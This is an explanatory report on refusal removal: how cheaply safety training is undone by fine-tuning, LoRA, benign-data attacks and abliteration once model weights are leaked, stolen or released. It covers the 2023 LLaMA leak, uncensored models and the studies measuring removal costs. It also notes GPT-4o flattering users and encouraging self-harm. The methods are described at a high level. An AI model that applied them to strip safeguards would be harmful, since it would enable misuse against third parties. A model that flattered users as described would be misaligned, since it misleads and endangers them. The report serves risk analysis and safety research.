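# How cheaply safety training can be removed from stolen or leaked model weights

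## What is in a set of model weights, and which safeguards are not

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next and adding it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic build chat assistants on these models and train them to decline some requests, such as for help with a weapon or a break-in. This is called safety training. Anyone who holds a full copy of the model can undo it, because the copy is a set of numbers that they can change. Refusal removal means any such change that makes a safety-trained model stop declining requests. It is common, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, mention thousands of published text models that users have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

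### Weights and the stages of training

CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes a model's weights as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts its size at 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain chemistry questions both come from arithmetic on the same numbers, so the file has no separate line about weapons that someone could read or delete.

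Developers make a chat model in stages, each of which changes the weights from the stage before. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. A training program has the model guess each next word in an enormous amount of text, then adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. Few developers publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published them for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then on 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on long documents. For the version with 32 billion weights, this took about 47 days, and everything after it took about nine. At $2 per hour for each of 1,024 processors, the 56 days come to $2.75 million.

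Pretraining produces a base model. It already contains most of the finished product's knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

Instruction training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model on these rankings to score answers as a contractor would, and used its scores to adjust GPT-3 towards answers that people rated higher. Contractors preferred the result to plain GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT with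 1.3 billion weights to plain GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

Safety training uses the same methods, but its examples and rankings favour refusing harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT without this aim and let it answer such requests. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They added that their techniques could also teach a model to refuse.

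A developer usually has several sets of weights for what the public regards as one model. These include the base model and the released model, which has been trained to refuse some requests. The developer may also keep a helpful-only model for testing, which follows instructions but has not learned to refuse. These categories can overlap. Olmo 3's base model, for example, was trained on data that included instruction examples. Still, it matters which set someone obtains, because a helpful-only model has no refusals to remove. A base model has few if any, though its holder must still teach it to follow instructions.

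### Refusals, external safeguards and missing knowledge

Chat models have three kinds of protection against misuse, and only two of them are part of the weights.

Learned refusals are stored in the weights, so every copy includes them, and anyone who holds a copy can train or edit them away. Casper and colleagues argue that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that developers can at most hope to make this laborious. Safeguards that are laborious to undo are called tamper-resistant.

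External safeguards operate around the model on the developer's systems. They include filters that block dangerous questions or answers, checks on who holds an account, and staff and software that watch for abuse. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported their accounts. It could do so because customers can reach Claude, a closed model, only through the company's service. A copy of the weights contains none of these safeguards. A developer who publishes a model can include a filter with the download, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

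Gaps in a model's knowledge are part of its weights, and removing its refusals does not fill them. If the pretraining text contained nothing on a dangerous subject, a model stripped of its refusals will answer questions about it, but badly. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering the pretraining data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added after pretraining did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats this finding but warns that filtering may also remove useful abilities. Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had no knowledge of biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

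### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small, chosen set of examples. It works the same way as pretraining but takes far less computing because it uses thousands of examples instead of trillions of tokens. For the largest InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the training on example answers and 60 for the training on scores, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second.) The two stages together take less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining. These figures leave out the cost of the human labels, a caveat raised in *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

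Those figures are from 2022, and the gap has since narrowed for models that reason at length before they answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counted the processor-hours used to train the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. Pretraining took about 1.05 million. Later training took 7,128 for the ordinary chat version, well under 1% of the pretraining total, and 96,561 for the reasoning version, or about 9%. The reasoning version took longer mostly because the model had to write out practice solutions that averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

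Someone who has a copy of the weights and only wants to remove the model's refusals avoids most of this expense. The weights already contain the reasoning skill and the benefit of the trial runs and failed experiments, which made up 82% of all the computing for Olmo 3 in Morrison and colleagues' count (excluding the machine-written training data).

LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, cuts the cost further. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA freezes each original matrix *W₀* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape, so that the model computes with

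*W = W₀ + BA*.

A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. If *B* has 1,000 rows and two columns, and *A* has two rows and 1,000 columns, they hold 4,000 between them. The method works because the change that a new task requires is usually much simpler than the matrix itself. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues trained about one ten-thousandth as many numbers as full fine-tuning would, producing a 35-megabyte file to use with the 350-gigabyte model. Memory needs during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and could fall no lower because the machine must still load the whole original. The small file works with any copy of that original, so one person can do the training and many others can use the result. Editing the weights directly, a method popularly called abliteration, can also end refusals without any training.

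### How researchers measure the loss of safety

Researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after trying to remove its safety training. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. The attack success rate is the share it answers, as judged by a person or an automatic grader. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) treats the two rates as summing to 100%, which is true only if every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success. Volkov acknowledges that a model with a high attack success rate may be producing gibberish.

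Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how far this can mislead. A jailbreak is a trick in the wording of a request that gets past a model's refusals without any change to its weights. An earlier paper had reported that merely translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, with a truncated reply about explosives as its example. Souly and colleagues repeated the test, read the replies in full and found nothing a bomb-maker could act on. They then had people rate 1,361 replies from several models for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest automatic method, which searches a reply for stock phrases of refusal, overrated the replies by 0.48 on average. Their own grader, which came within about 0.01, gives zero to a refusal and otherwise averages two marks:

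score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Better graders have not solved the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders against human labels. One of the two collections it used contained 330 replies in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had not refused, and people had marked only 73 of them as successful attacks.

| Test set | Requests | How it scores a reply | A known weakness |
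|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 (Volkov gives 500) | Originally, a search for phrases of refusal | 24 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, by Souly and colleagues' count |
| HarmBench | 510 | A classifier trained for the task | Includes requests for copyrighted text, on which all known methods did poorly in 2024, according to Volkov |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | A yes-or-no verdict from a general language model | On the 330 replies, about a third of its "successes" were failures by the human labels in Mu's test |
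| StrongREJECT | 313 | A check for refusal, then marks for specific and convincing detail | Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour |

Changing the weights can also damage a model's general skills, so researchers test capability as well as safety. They often use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. If the score stays about the same, the model has probably kept those skills.

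An example with invented numbers shows how the measures interact. Suppose a researcher has 200 harmful requests, a general exam and four models. The first is a released model with its safety training intact. Two people have removed the refusals from copies of this model, carefully in copy A and clumsily in copy B. Copy C comes from a similar model whose developer filtered the dangerous subjects out of the pretraining text, and its refusals have also been carefully removed.

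| | Released model | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests declined, of 200 | 190 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Refusal rate | 95% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Answers an expert finds correct and usable | 2 | 114 | 30 | 10 |
| True success rate | 1% | 57% | 15% | 5% |
| Success rate from an imperfect grader | 2% | 67% | 36% | 28% |
| General exam | 70% | 69% | 43% | 69% |

Refusal rates alone don't show how dangerous a copy is. Copy B refuses least, but copy A gives nearly four times as many usable answers because B's retraining badly damaged the model, as its exam results show. Exam results can't distinguish copy C from A, since both do equally well on general questions, but C can give a criminal almost no useful help.

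The fifth row assumes a grader that recognises every usable answer but also counts one useless reply in four as usable, perhaps because a confident wrong recipe reads much like a right one. If *u* is the share of requests that get a usable answer and *v* the share that get a useless one, the reported success rate is *u* + 0.25*v*. For copy C that is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.28, more than five times the true rate. Grader error makes up a larger share of reported success for weaker models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) analyses this bias in general and criticises test sets whose "harmful" requests are harmless. Researchers also differ in how many attempts they allow per request and how they combine them, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) treats separately from grader accuracy. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore seldom comparable, and a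 before-and-after comparison within one study is better evidence.

A low refusal rate shows only that a model is willing to answer. It takes experts or a grader that checks content to judge whether the answers are correct. Even correct answers to a set like StrongREJECT, whose questions can be answered with an hour of searching, would not show that the model helps with the steps a criminal finds hard. Jailbreak results also do not fully apply to stripped copies. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at getting past refusals also tended to make a model's answers worse, whereas a stripped copy can be asked in plain words. The one stripped model in their tests often gave high-quality harmful answers.

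### Theft, leak and open release

Model weights can leave a developer's control through open release, leak, or theft. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight. In a leak, someone the developer gave a copy to shares it without permission, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. In a theft, someone takes weights the developer meant to keep private, which is the danger for closed models.

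A person with a full copy of a model's weights can do the same things with it whether it was downloaded, leaked or stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can use and modify downloaded models without oversight or control by the original developer, and the same is true of stolen ones. The developer also cannot recall the copy. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

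Experiments on open-weight models are therefore fair evidence about stolen ones, although a stolen model may have less protection. Developers who plan to publish weights know that strangers will tamper with them, so they can filter the training data or test a copy with its safety training removed before release. Developers who plan to keep weights private can rely on filters and account checks that run outside the model, which a thief does not get. If the thief takes the helpful-only version, it will have no refusals.

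## The 2023 LLaMA leak and the uncensored models built from it

In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, on the open internet. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's private language model had leaked. LLaMA had not been trained to refuse requests, so there was no safety training to remove. The chatbots that others soon built on it did sometimes refuse, because they were trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and within weeks hobbyists were building versions that did not refuse.

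### The leak and Meta's response

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), limited the models to non-commercial research. People in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case, which it said would prevent misuse. Meta sent approved applicants the weights themselves. The models were unusually good for their size. *LLaMA*, by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta, reports that the 13-billion-weight version ran on a single processor and beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most tests.

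About a week later, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. Torrent users download files from one another's computers, so there is no central copy for a company to delete. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the evening of 2 March, Indian time, and reports that it contained the smallest and largest versions. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, saying it would save bandwidth.

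Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, published an account of what happened next. While waiting for the torrent, he found that the leaker had accidentally included their private download link from Meta. It still worked, so he told everyone. Meta shut the link off within two hours. Presser then spent about 90 minutes copying the files to another company's servers and announced the new address. He assumed thousands of people downloaded the models from it. He thought the leaker was an approved applicant and that Meta could identify them from the link.

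At The Verge's request, Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to the official version of LLaMA, compared it with the leaked version and confirmed that they matched. Programmers soon got LLaMA working on ordinary equipment. On 12 March, one of them ran it on a Raspberry Pi hobbyist computer with 4 gigabytes of memory (Willison, 2023, *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*).

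Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its approach to releasing the model balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would keep sharing its research openly. Meta also began asking websites to take down copies of the model. In a notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's page, which helped people download the weights, and alleged that most of other users' copies of the page also infringed its copyright. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages in the network of copies.

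The notice could remove pages from one website, but it did not affect the torrent or copies already on people's machines. Meta could not get the weights back, even though it knew about the leak within days, had a legal claim that GitHub accepted, and probably had the means to identify the leaker.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks, and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to stop the weights spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers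 instead.

They also conceded that many experts had made a compelling case that open access helps outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and they worried that concentrating AI in a few companies would entrench those companies. Their main objection was that a company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, whereas a model like LLaMA will always be available to criminals.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told a staff meeting that Meta remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. He said LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since published a model better than LLaMA. He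 thought regulating how people use a technology was often wiser than regulating access to it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the letter as a veiled threat that could discourage companies from releasing open models even if Congress passed no law.

Some criticism came from people who favoured open research. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would make companies less willing to trust academics with their models. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

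### Why the leak removed no safety training

The senators wrote that ChatGPT had refused to write a note in which the sender poses as someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA had written it. They said LLaMA had also given answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism, and concluded that Meta had done little to restrict the model. Their observation fits what Meta published about LLaMA, but they were comparing a base model with a finished assistant.

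Touvron and colleagues pretrained the LLaMA models on about 1.4 trillion tokens of public text, two-thirds of it from a general web crawl. They removed low-quality pages with a filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia and the pages it cites. They did not train the models to refuse. In one side experiment, they gave the largest version instruction training, which raised its score on MMLU, a general exam, from 63.4% to 68.9%. They were trying to improve task performance, and the paper does not report a refusal rate for the resulting model.

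Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card*, a short technical summary for users, describes LLaMA as a base model that "has not been trained with human feedback" and can therefore produce toxic or offensive content. Meta warned against building products on it without further work on the risks. The only mitigation listed on the card is the filter on web pages.

The toxicity tests in the paper show how a base model responds when told to behave well. Touvron and colleagues gave each version about 100,000 sentence openings to complete, and an automatic service scored each completion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Adding an instruction to complete the sentence in a polite, respectful and unbiased way lowered the average score slightly for the three smaller versions. The score rose from 0.128 to 0.141 for the largest version, which, as a base model, treated the instruction as more text to continue.

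Early users ran into the same problem and often took it for poor quality. Presser told The Verge that instead of asking LLaMA what the theory of relativity is, users should type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let it finish. Analytics India Magazine reprints LLaMA's reply to a question about the meaning of life, which begins with happiness and drifts within a few sentences to "I'm not really a party girl." People with the leaked files therefore had no safety training to remove and only needed to add instruction training.

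### Alpaca and Vicuna

On 6 March, Presser predicted that someone would turn LLaMA into a private equivalent of ChatGPT within two years at most. Within a week, researchers at Stanford University had built something close to it. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They had text-davinci-003, a finished OpenAI model related to ChatGPT, write the examples instead of paying people to do it, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT. The whole project cost less than $600, and in a preliminary evaluation Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003.

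Researchers from four American universities followed on 30 March with Vicuna, which they made by training the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared on a public website. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at about $300. The researchers had GPT-4 compare Vicuna's answers with ChatGPT's and reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though they called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

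Here too, fine-tuning cost far less than pretraining. Touvron and colleagues list 82,432 processor-hours for pretraining the smallest LLaMA and 135,168 for the next smallest. Presser put the rental price of that type of processor at about $2 an hour, so pretraining the two models would cost about $165,000 and $270,000. The Stanford team therefore spent less than 0.4% of what pretraining their model would have cost, and the Vicuna team about 0.1%. This comparison slightly favors the two teams, since they also relied on OpenAI's work for their examples.

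If a user shared a conversation in which ChatGPT had refused a request, the refusal could end up in Vicuna's training data as an example to imitate. Vicuna learned to refuse requests the same way it learned to fulfil them, by copying ChatGPT. Alpaca could learn refusals only from text-davinci-003. Neither model's builders did the kind of safety training that OpenAI gave its own models. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind Alpaca, stated that the team had not designed adequate safety measures and that Alpaca was not ready for general use. The team later closed its public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

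### Models trained without the refusals

By May 2023 hobbyists were publishing "uncensored" versions of chatbots based on LLaMA. They took training examples like those used for Vicuna, deleted the ones in which the assistant refused or lectured the user, and trained a LLaMA model on the rest. Since the process was otherwise the same, it cost about as much as training the original chatbot.

The people who built the uncensored models started from a base model that had no refusals and avoided teaching it any, so they were not removing refusals in the strict sense. Because the base model had no safety training, their success is very little evidence of how well such training resists an attack. To test that, researchers needed a thoroughly safety-trained model with downloadable weights. Meta published one, Llama 2-Chat, in July 2023.

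The best-known defence of uncensored models is a May 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*, by Eric Hartford, a software engineer who had made several of them. He agreed that a public chatbot should not explain how to make bombs, and he thought OpenAI's choices were good for general purposes, but he gave four reasons for having uncensored models too. He argued that ChatGPT's refusals reflect American culture and politics, and that other groups should be able to have models that suit them. Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it or researching an unpleasant subject. A program that runs on someone's own computer should do what its owner asks. And anyone who wants to add their own rules to a model needs to start from one without somebody else's rules.

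The first two reasons are strongest for subjects that people reasonably disagree about or that are dangerous only in fiction. Critics can accept both reasons and still object to the method, because deleting every refusal from the training examples removes refusals to help with a bomb as well as refusals to write a villain. A model's maker could keep some refusals, but sorting them takes more work and judgement.

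Ownership is a weaker argument when the harm falls on someone else. Presser, who was broadly in favour of open models, gave an example. He hoped to connect a model to his phone to book his medical appointments, and pointed out that a criminal could use the same setup to call elderly people all day and trick them out of their bank details. He still expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, because he thought that misusing a language model takes talent, dedication and time, which criminals tend to lack. That was a guess about criminals in 2023, and it becomes less reassuring as models get easier to use.

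Hartford's last reason has a practical basis, since developers keep helpful-only models partly for similar purposes. But people who download an uncensored model don't have to add any rules to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had a more general worry about the leak. CyberScoop quotes him as writing that nobody fully knows what these models can do, so each widely distributed one increases the chance that someone finds a dangerous ability in it.

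### Predicted and reported misuse

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," according to The Verge. CyberScoop wrote that turning LLaMA to harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill, but that people could easily use it for spam and disinformation. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were sceptical, noting that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time but that there did not seem to be any documented cases. Their definition of malicious use, however, excluded students' cheating and websites full of machine-written spam.

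The senators had good reason to collect cases, but three months after the leak they cited only two that involved LLaMA. In their more serious examples, people had made pornographic fakes with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the time, describes a third LLaMA case. All three LLaMA cases involved the first version of the model.

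| Reported case | Model | What happened | Did it depend on the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder, the dating service | LLaMA | People generated profiles and automated their conversations | Probably, since the press report that the senators cite describes the model as leaked |
| Stanford's Alpaca demonstration | LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | It gave incorrect information and troubling replies, and Stanford closed it | Nothing suggests so |
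| A chatbot on Discord, a messaging service | LLaMA 13B | Users prompted it to produce hate speech | Not by its maker's account, since he said he had downloaded the model legitimately |

None of these is phishing or fraud, though someone who chats with an automated Tinder match may well feel deceived. The Alpaca case is a faulty research demonstration, and *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the Stanford team held back its weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

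Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, attributed the missing spam to cost. Spammers already had much cheaper ways to write their messages, he told VentureBeat, so they would not bother with a language model. Prakash had an interest in the question, because his company was building an open replica of LLaMA. His argument also applies better to bulk spam than to the personalised messages that Ladish had in mind, which are expensive to write by hand.

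Little can be concluded from the short list, because a person who runs LLaMA at home leaves no record with Meta or anyone else, and the recipient of a fraudulent email can seldom tell which model wrote it, if any did. Misuse of ChatGPT was easier to document partly because OpenAI could see it. The evidence from 2023 is therefore consistent with either very little criminal use of LLaMA or a moderate amount that nobody traced.

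*Malla* (2024), by Zilong Lin and colleagues, studied malicious chatbots offered in underground markets and elsewhere online. Some ran on uncensored open models, including descendants of LLaMA and Llama 2, and others jailbroke commercial models such as OpenAI's. Meta had published Llama 2 openly, so only the descendants of the first LLaMA could have come from the leak.

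## What refusal removal costs, from Llama 2 to the largest open models

Meta put a great deal of work into Llama 2-Chat's refusals. Its technical paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes three stages of safety training. Meta first collected provocative requests, paired them with safe answers and trained the model to imitate those answers. It then trained a second model to score answers for safety and used the scores to adjust the chat model. Finally, it added a reminder to be safe and responsible before requests, collected the model's answers and trained it to give such answers without the reminder. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people for the first stage alone. By early November, less than four months after the release, four studies had reported weakening or removing the refusals, and the highest budget any of them gave was under $200.

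### Llama 2-Chat in 2023

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, including the two smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat, on 100 harmful questions with answers. This took less than one GPU-hour, meaning an hour on a single graphics processor. They then asked each model 200 harmful questions on subjects the 100 examples had not covered. The original models had answered between 0% and 25.5% of such questions, and the retrained ones answered at least 98%. Llama 2-Chat 13B, which has 13 billion weights, went from 0% to 99.5%.

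Fifty examples brought that model to 93%, and 500 brought it to 100%. The training examples were all in English, yet the model also stopped refusing in Chinese and French. Its average score on six tests of general skills fell only from 55.8 to 55.1, with the largest loss in school mathematics (43.1 to 40.6). Yang and colleagues worked on chat models because base models are poor at following instructions. A person who holds both versions of a model therefore has reason to start from the safety-trained one, since the developer has already paid for its instruction training.

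In the same month, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, on 10 examples through the company's own fine-tuning service. This cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with most harmful requests. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the work, reports the same result for Llama 2-Chat. Gade and colleagues describe a more modest result for the smallest version of Llama 2-Chat, which gave harmful responses to half of the test prompts when allowed ten attempts at each. Ten examples seem to damage refusals badly, and a hundred seem to remove them.

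Qi's team also trained the models on harmless datasets that researchers commonly use to improve general skills. The models then answered more harmful requests, though safety fell less than it did after training on harmful examples. Henderson and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly removes guardrails and exposes behaviour the model already had. They give the example of a company that adapts a model for a school app and unknowingly weakens its refusals.

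Gade and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2-Chat 13B, instead of using the cheaper LoRA method, for less than $200 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. On AdvBench, the model's refusal rate on the first try fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and it refused none of the requests when given three tries at each. The "uncensored" model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard among those built on Llama 2 13B refused 13.26% on the first try. On eight general tests, Gade and colleagues' model did slightly worse than the original on most and slightly better on one.

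In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2-Chat model, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. Yang and colleagues had not tried this because they lacked the hardware. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA and stored the frozen weights at lower precision, which shrank the model enough to train on one rented GPU. Their budget of less than $200 included generating the training examples by machine. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained one refused 5. The model's score on MMLU, the general exam, went from 62% to 63%.

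They added 103 requests for copyrighted material, a subject absent from the training examples. Refusals rose to 1.9% of the enlarged list, which implies about a dozen refusals among the 103, so the training had removed most refusals even on this new subject. They also tried a simple jailbreak prompt on the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models, which still refused between 35% and 55% of requests. Retraining was therefore far more reliable.

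### Llama 3 and the models of 2026

In 2024, Volkov removed the refusals from Llama 3. Ordinary LoRA training took 5 minutes and less than $0.50 for the version with 8 billion weights, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the one with 70 billion. He also did it for the smaller model in 30 minutes on a free online service. Newer methods cut the training time to 1 minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. Volkov puts their general saving at three- to fivefold, though the larger model's time fell by only a third. Scores on general tests fell very little, and harmful requests succeeded about as often as with the best jailbreaks. He expected the cost to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025.

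Researchers have since tested how little an attacker needs to supply. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used no harmful examples. They altered the answers to 1,000 ordinary questions so that training on them would disrupt refusals. They tested 13 open-weight models, with between 0.6 billion and 72 billion weights, and three closed ones. An automatic judge marked each reply as safe or unsafe. On AdvBench, safe replies fell from 94% to 34% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 100% to 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from almost 100% to 43% for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published in 2025.

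This result is weaker than what training on harmful examples achieved in 2023, and it cost more. With 100 or 200 examples the method did almost nothing. LoRA was not enough for some models, so the team retrained all the weights, mostly on four large GPUs. Some models also became less useful. Gpt-oss lost much of its ability to write database queries, while Google's Gemma 2 models kept most of theirs. The losses were greater on harder work such as mathematics.

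Guo and colleagues also provide newer evidence on accidental loss of safety, from models trained on the same kind of data with unaltered answers. The measured loss depended heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B gave 94% safe replies on AdvBench before the training and 88% after it, but on another list of unsafe requests it dropped from 79% to 35%. A company that checked its adapted model only against AdvBench might conclude that little had changed.

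Harmless data mainly appeals to people who train a model through its maker's service, because it helps them get past the software that screens their examples. People with their own copy of the weights don't need this secrecy, since nobody inspects what they train on, but harmless data would save them the work of collecting harmful examples. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) cites a method that reduces this work further. It makes a model stop refusing by training on a single prompt, without an example answer, and preserves the model's usefulness. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts and a scorer favours some over others, so it saves more on preparation than on computing.

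Abliteration requires neither training nor carefully prepared examples. Russinovich writes that it takes minutes on consumer hardware and that versions of popular models with refusals removed appear within days of release. In 2024, Volkov counted 20 days between the release of Llama 3 70B and the appearance of a good version with refusals removed.

The table collects the figures. Volkov is the source for the number of examples in the two studies above his. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

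| Study | Model | Money | Machine time | Examples | Refusals before and after | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | – | Under 1 GPU-hour | 100 | Harmful answers up from 0% to 99.5% | MMLU 54.6% to 54.5% |
| Henderson and colleagues, on work of 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, size unpublished | Under $0.20 | – | 10 | Answered most harmful requests afterwards | – |
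| Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200 | At most 133 GPU-hours at $1.50 each | About 18,000 | Refusals down from 99% to 2% | Slightly worse on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, with data | One GPU | About 5,000 | 744 of 783 refused, then 5 | MMLU 62% to 63% |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Under $0.50 | 5 minutes | Reused from the two studies above | Attack success close to the best jailbreaks | Little change |
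| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 | 45 minutes | Reused, as above | As above | Little change |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 1,000, all harmless | Safe replies down from 94% to 34% | – |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | – | – | 1,000, all harmless | Safe replies down from 99.6% to 43% | Large loss on database queries |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 1,000, all harmless | Safe replies down from 96% to 47% | – |

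### Removal compared with training

Llama 2-Chat 13B allows a direct comparison, because Meta published the computing it used to train the model. Gade and colleagues quote the figure as 368,640 GPU-hours. At their assumed price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to

368,640 × $1.50 = $552,960.

They removed the refusals for less than $200, so

$200 / $552,960 ≈ 0.00036,

or about one part in 2,800. The assumed price makes no difference to this ratio as long as it applies to both sides. At $2 per GPU-hour the training would cost $737,280 and the removal up to $267, and the ratio would stay the same. Yang and colleagues used less than one GPU-hour on a model of the same size. If their processors were similar to Meta's, the ratio for computing alone drops to about one in 370,000.

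The real gap between training and removal costs is probably wider, because counts like Meta's usually cover only the final training run. If trial runs and failed experiments used as large a share of computing at Meta as they did for Olmo 3 (82%), developing the 13B model cost more than $3 million in computing, and removing its refusals cost less than 1/15,000 as much.

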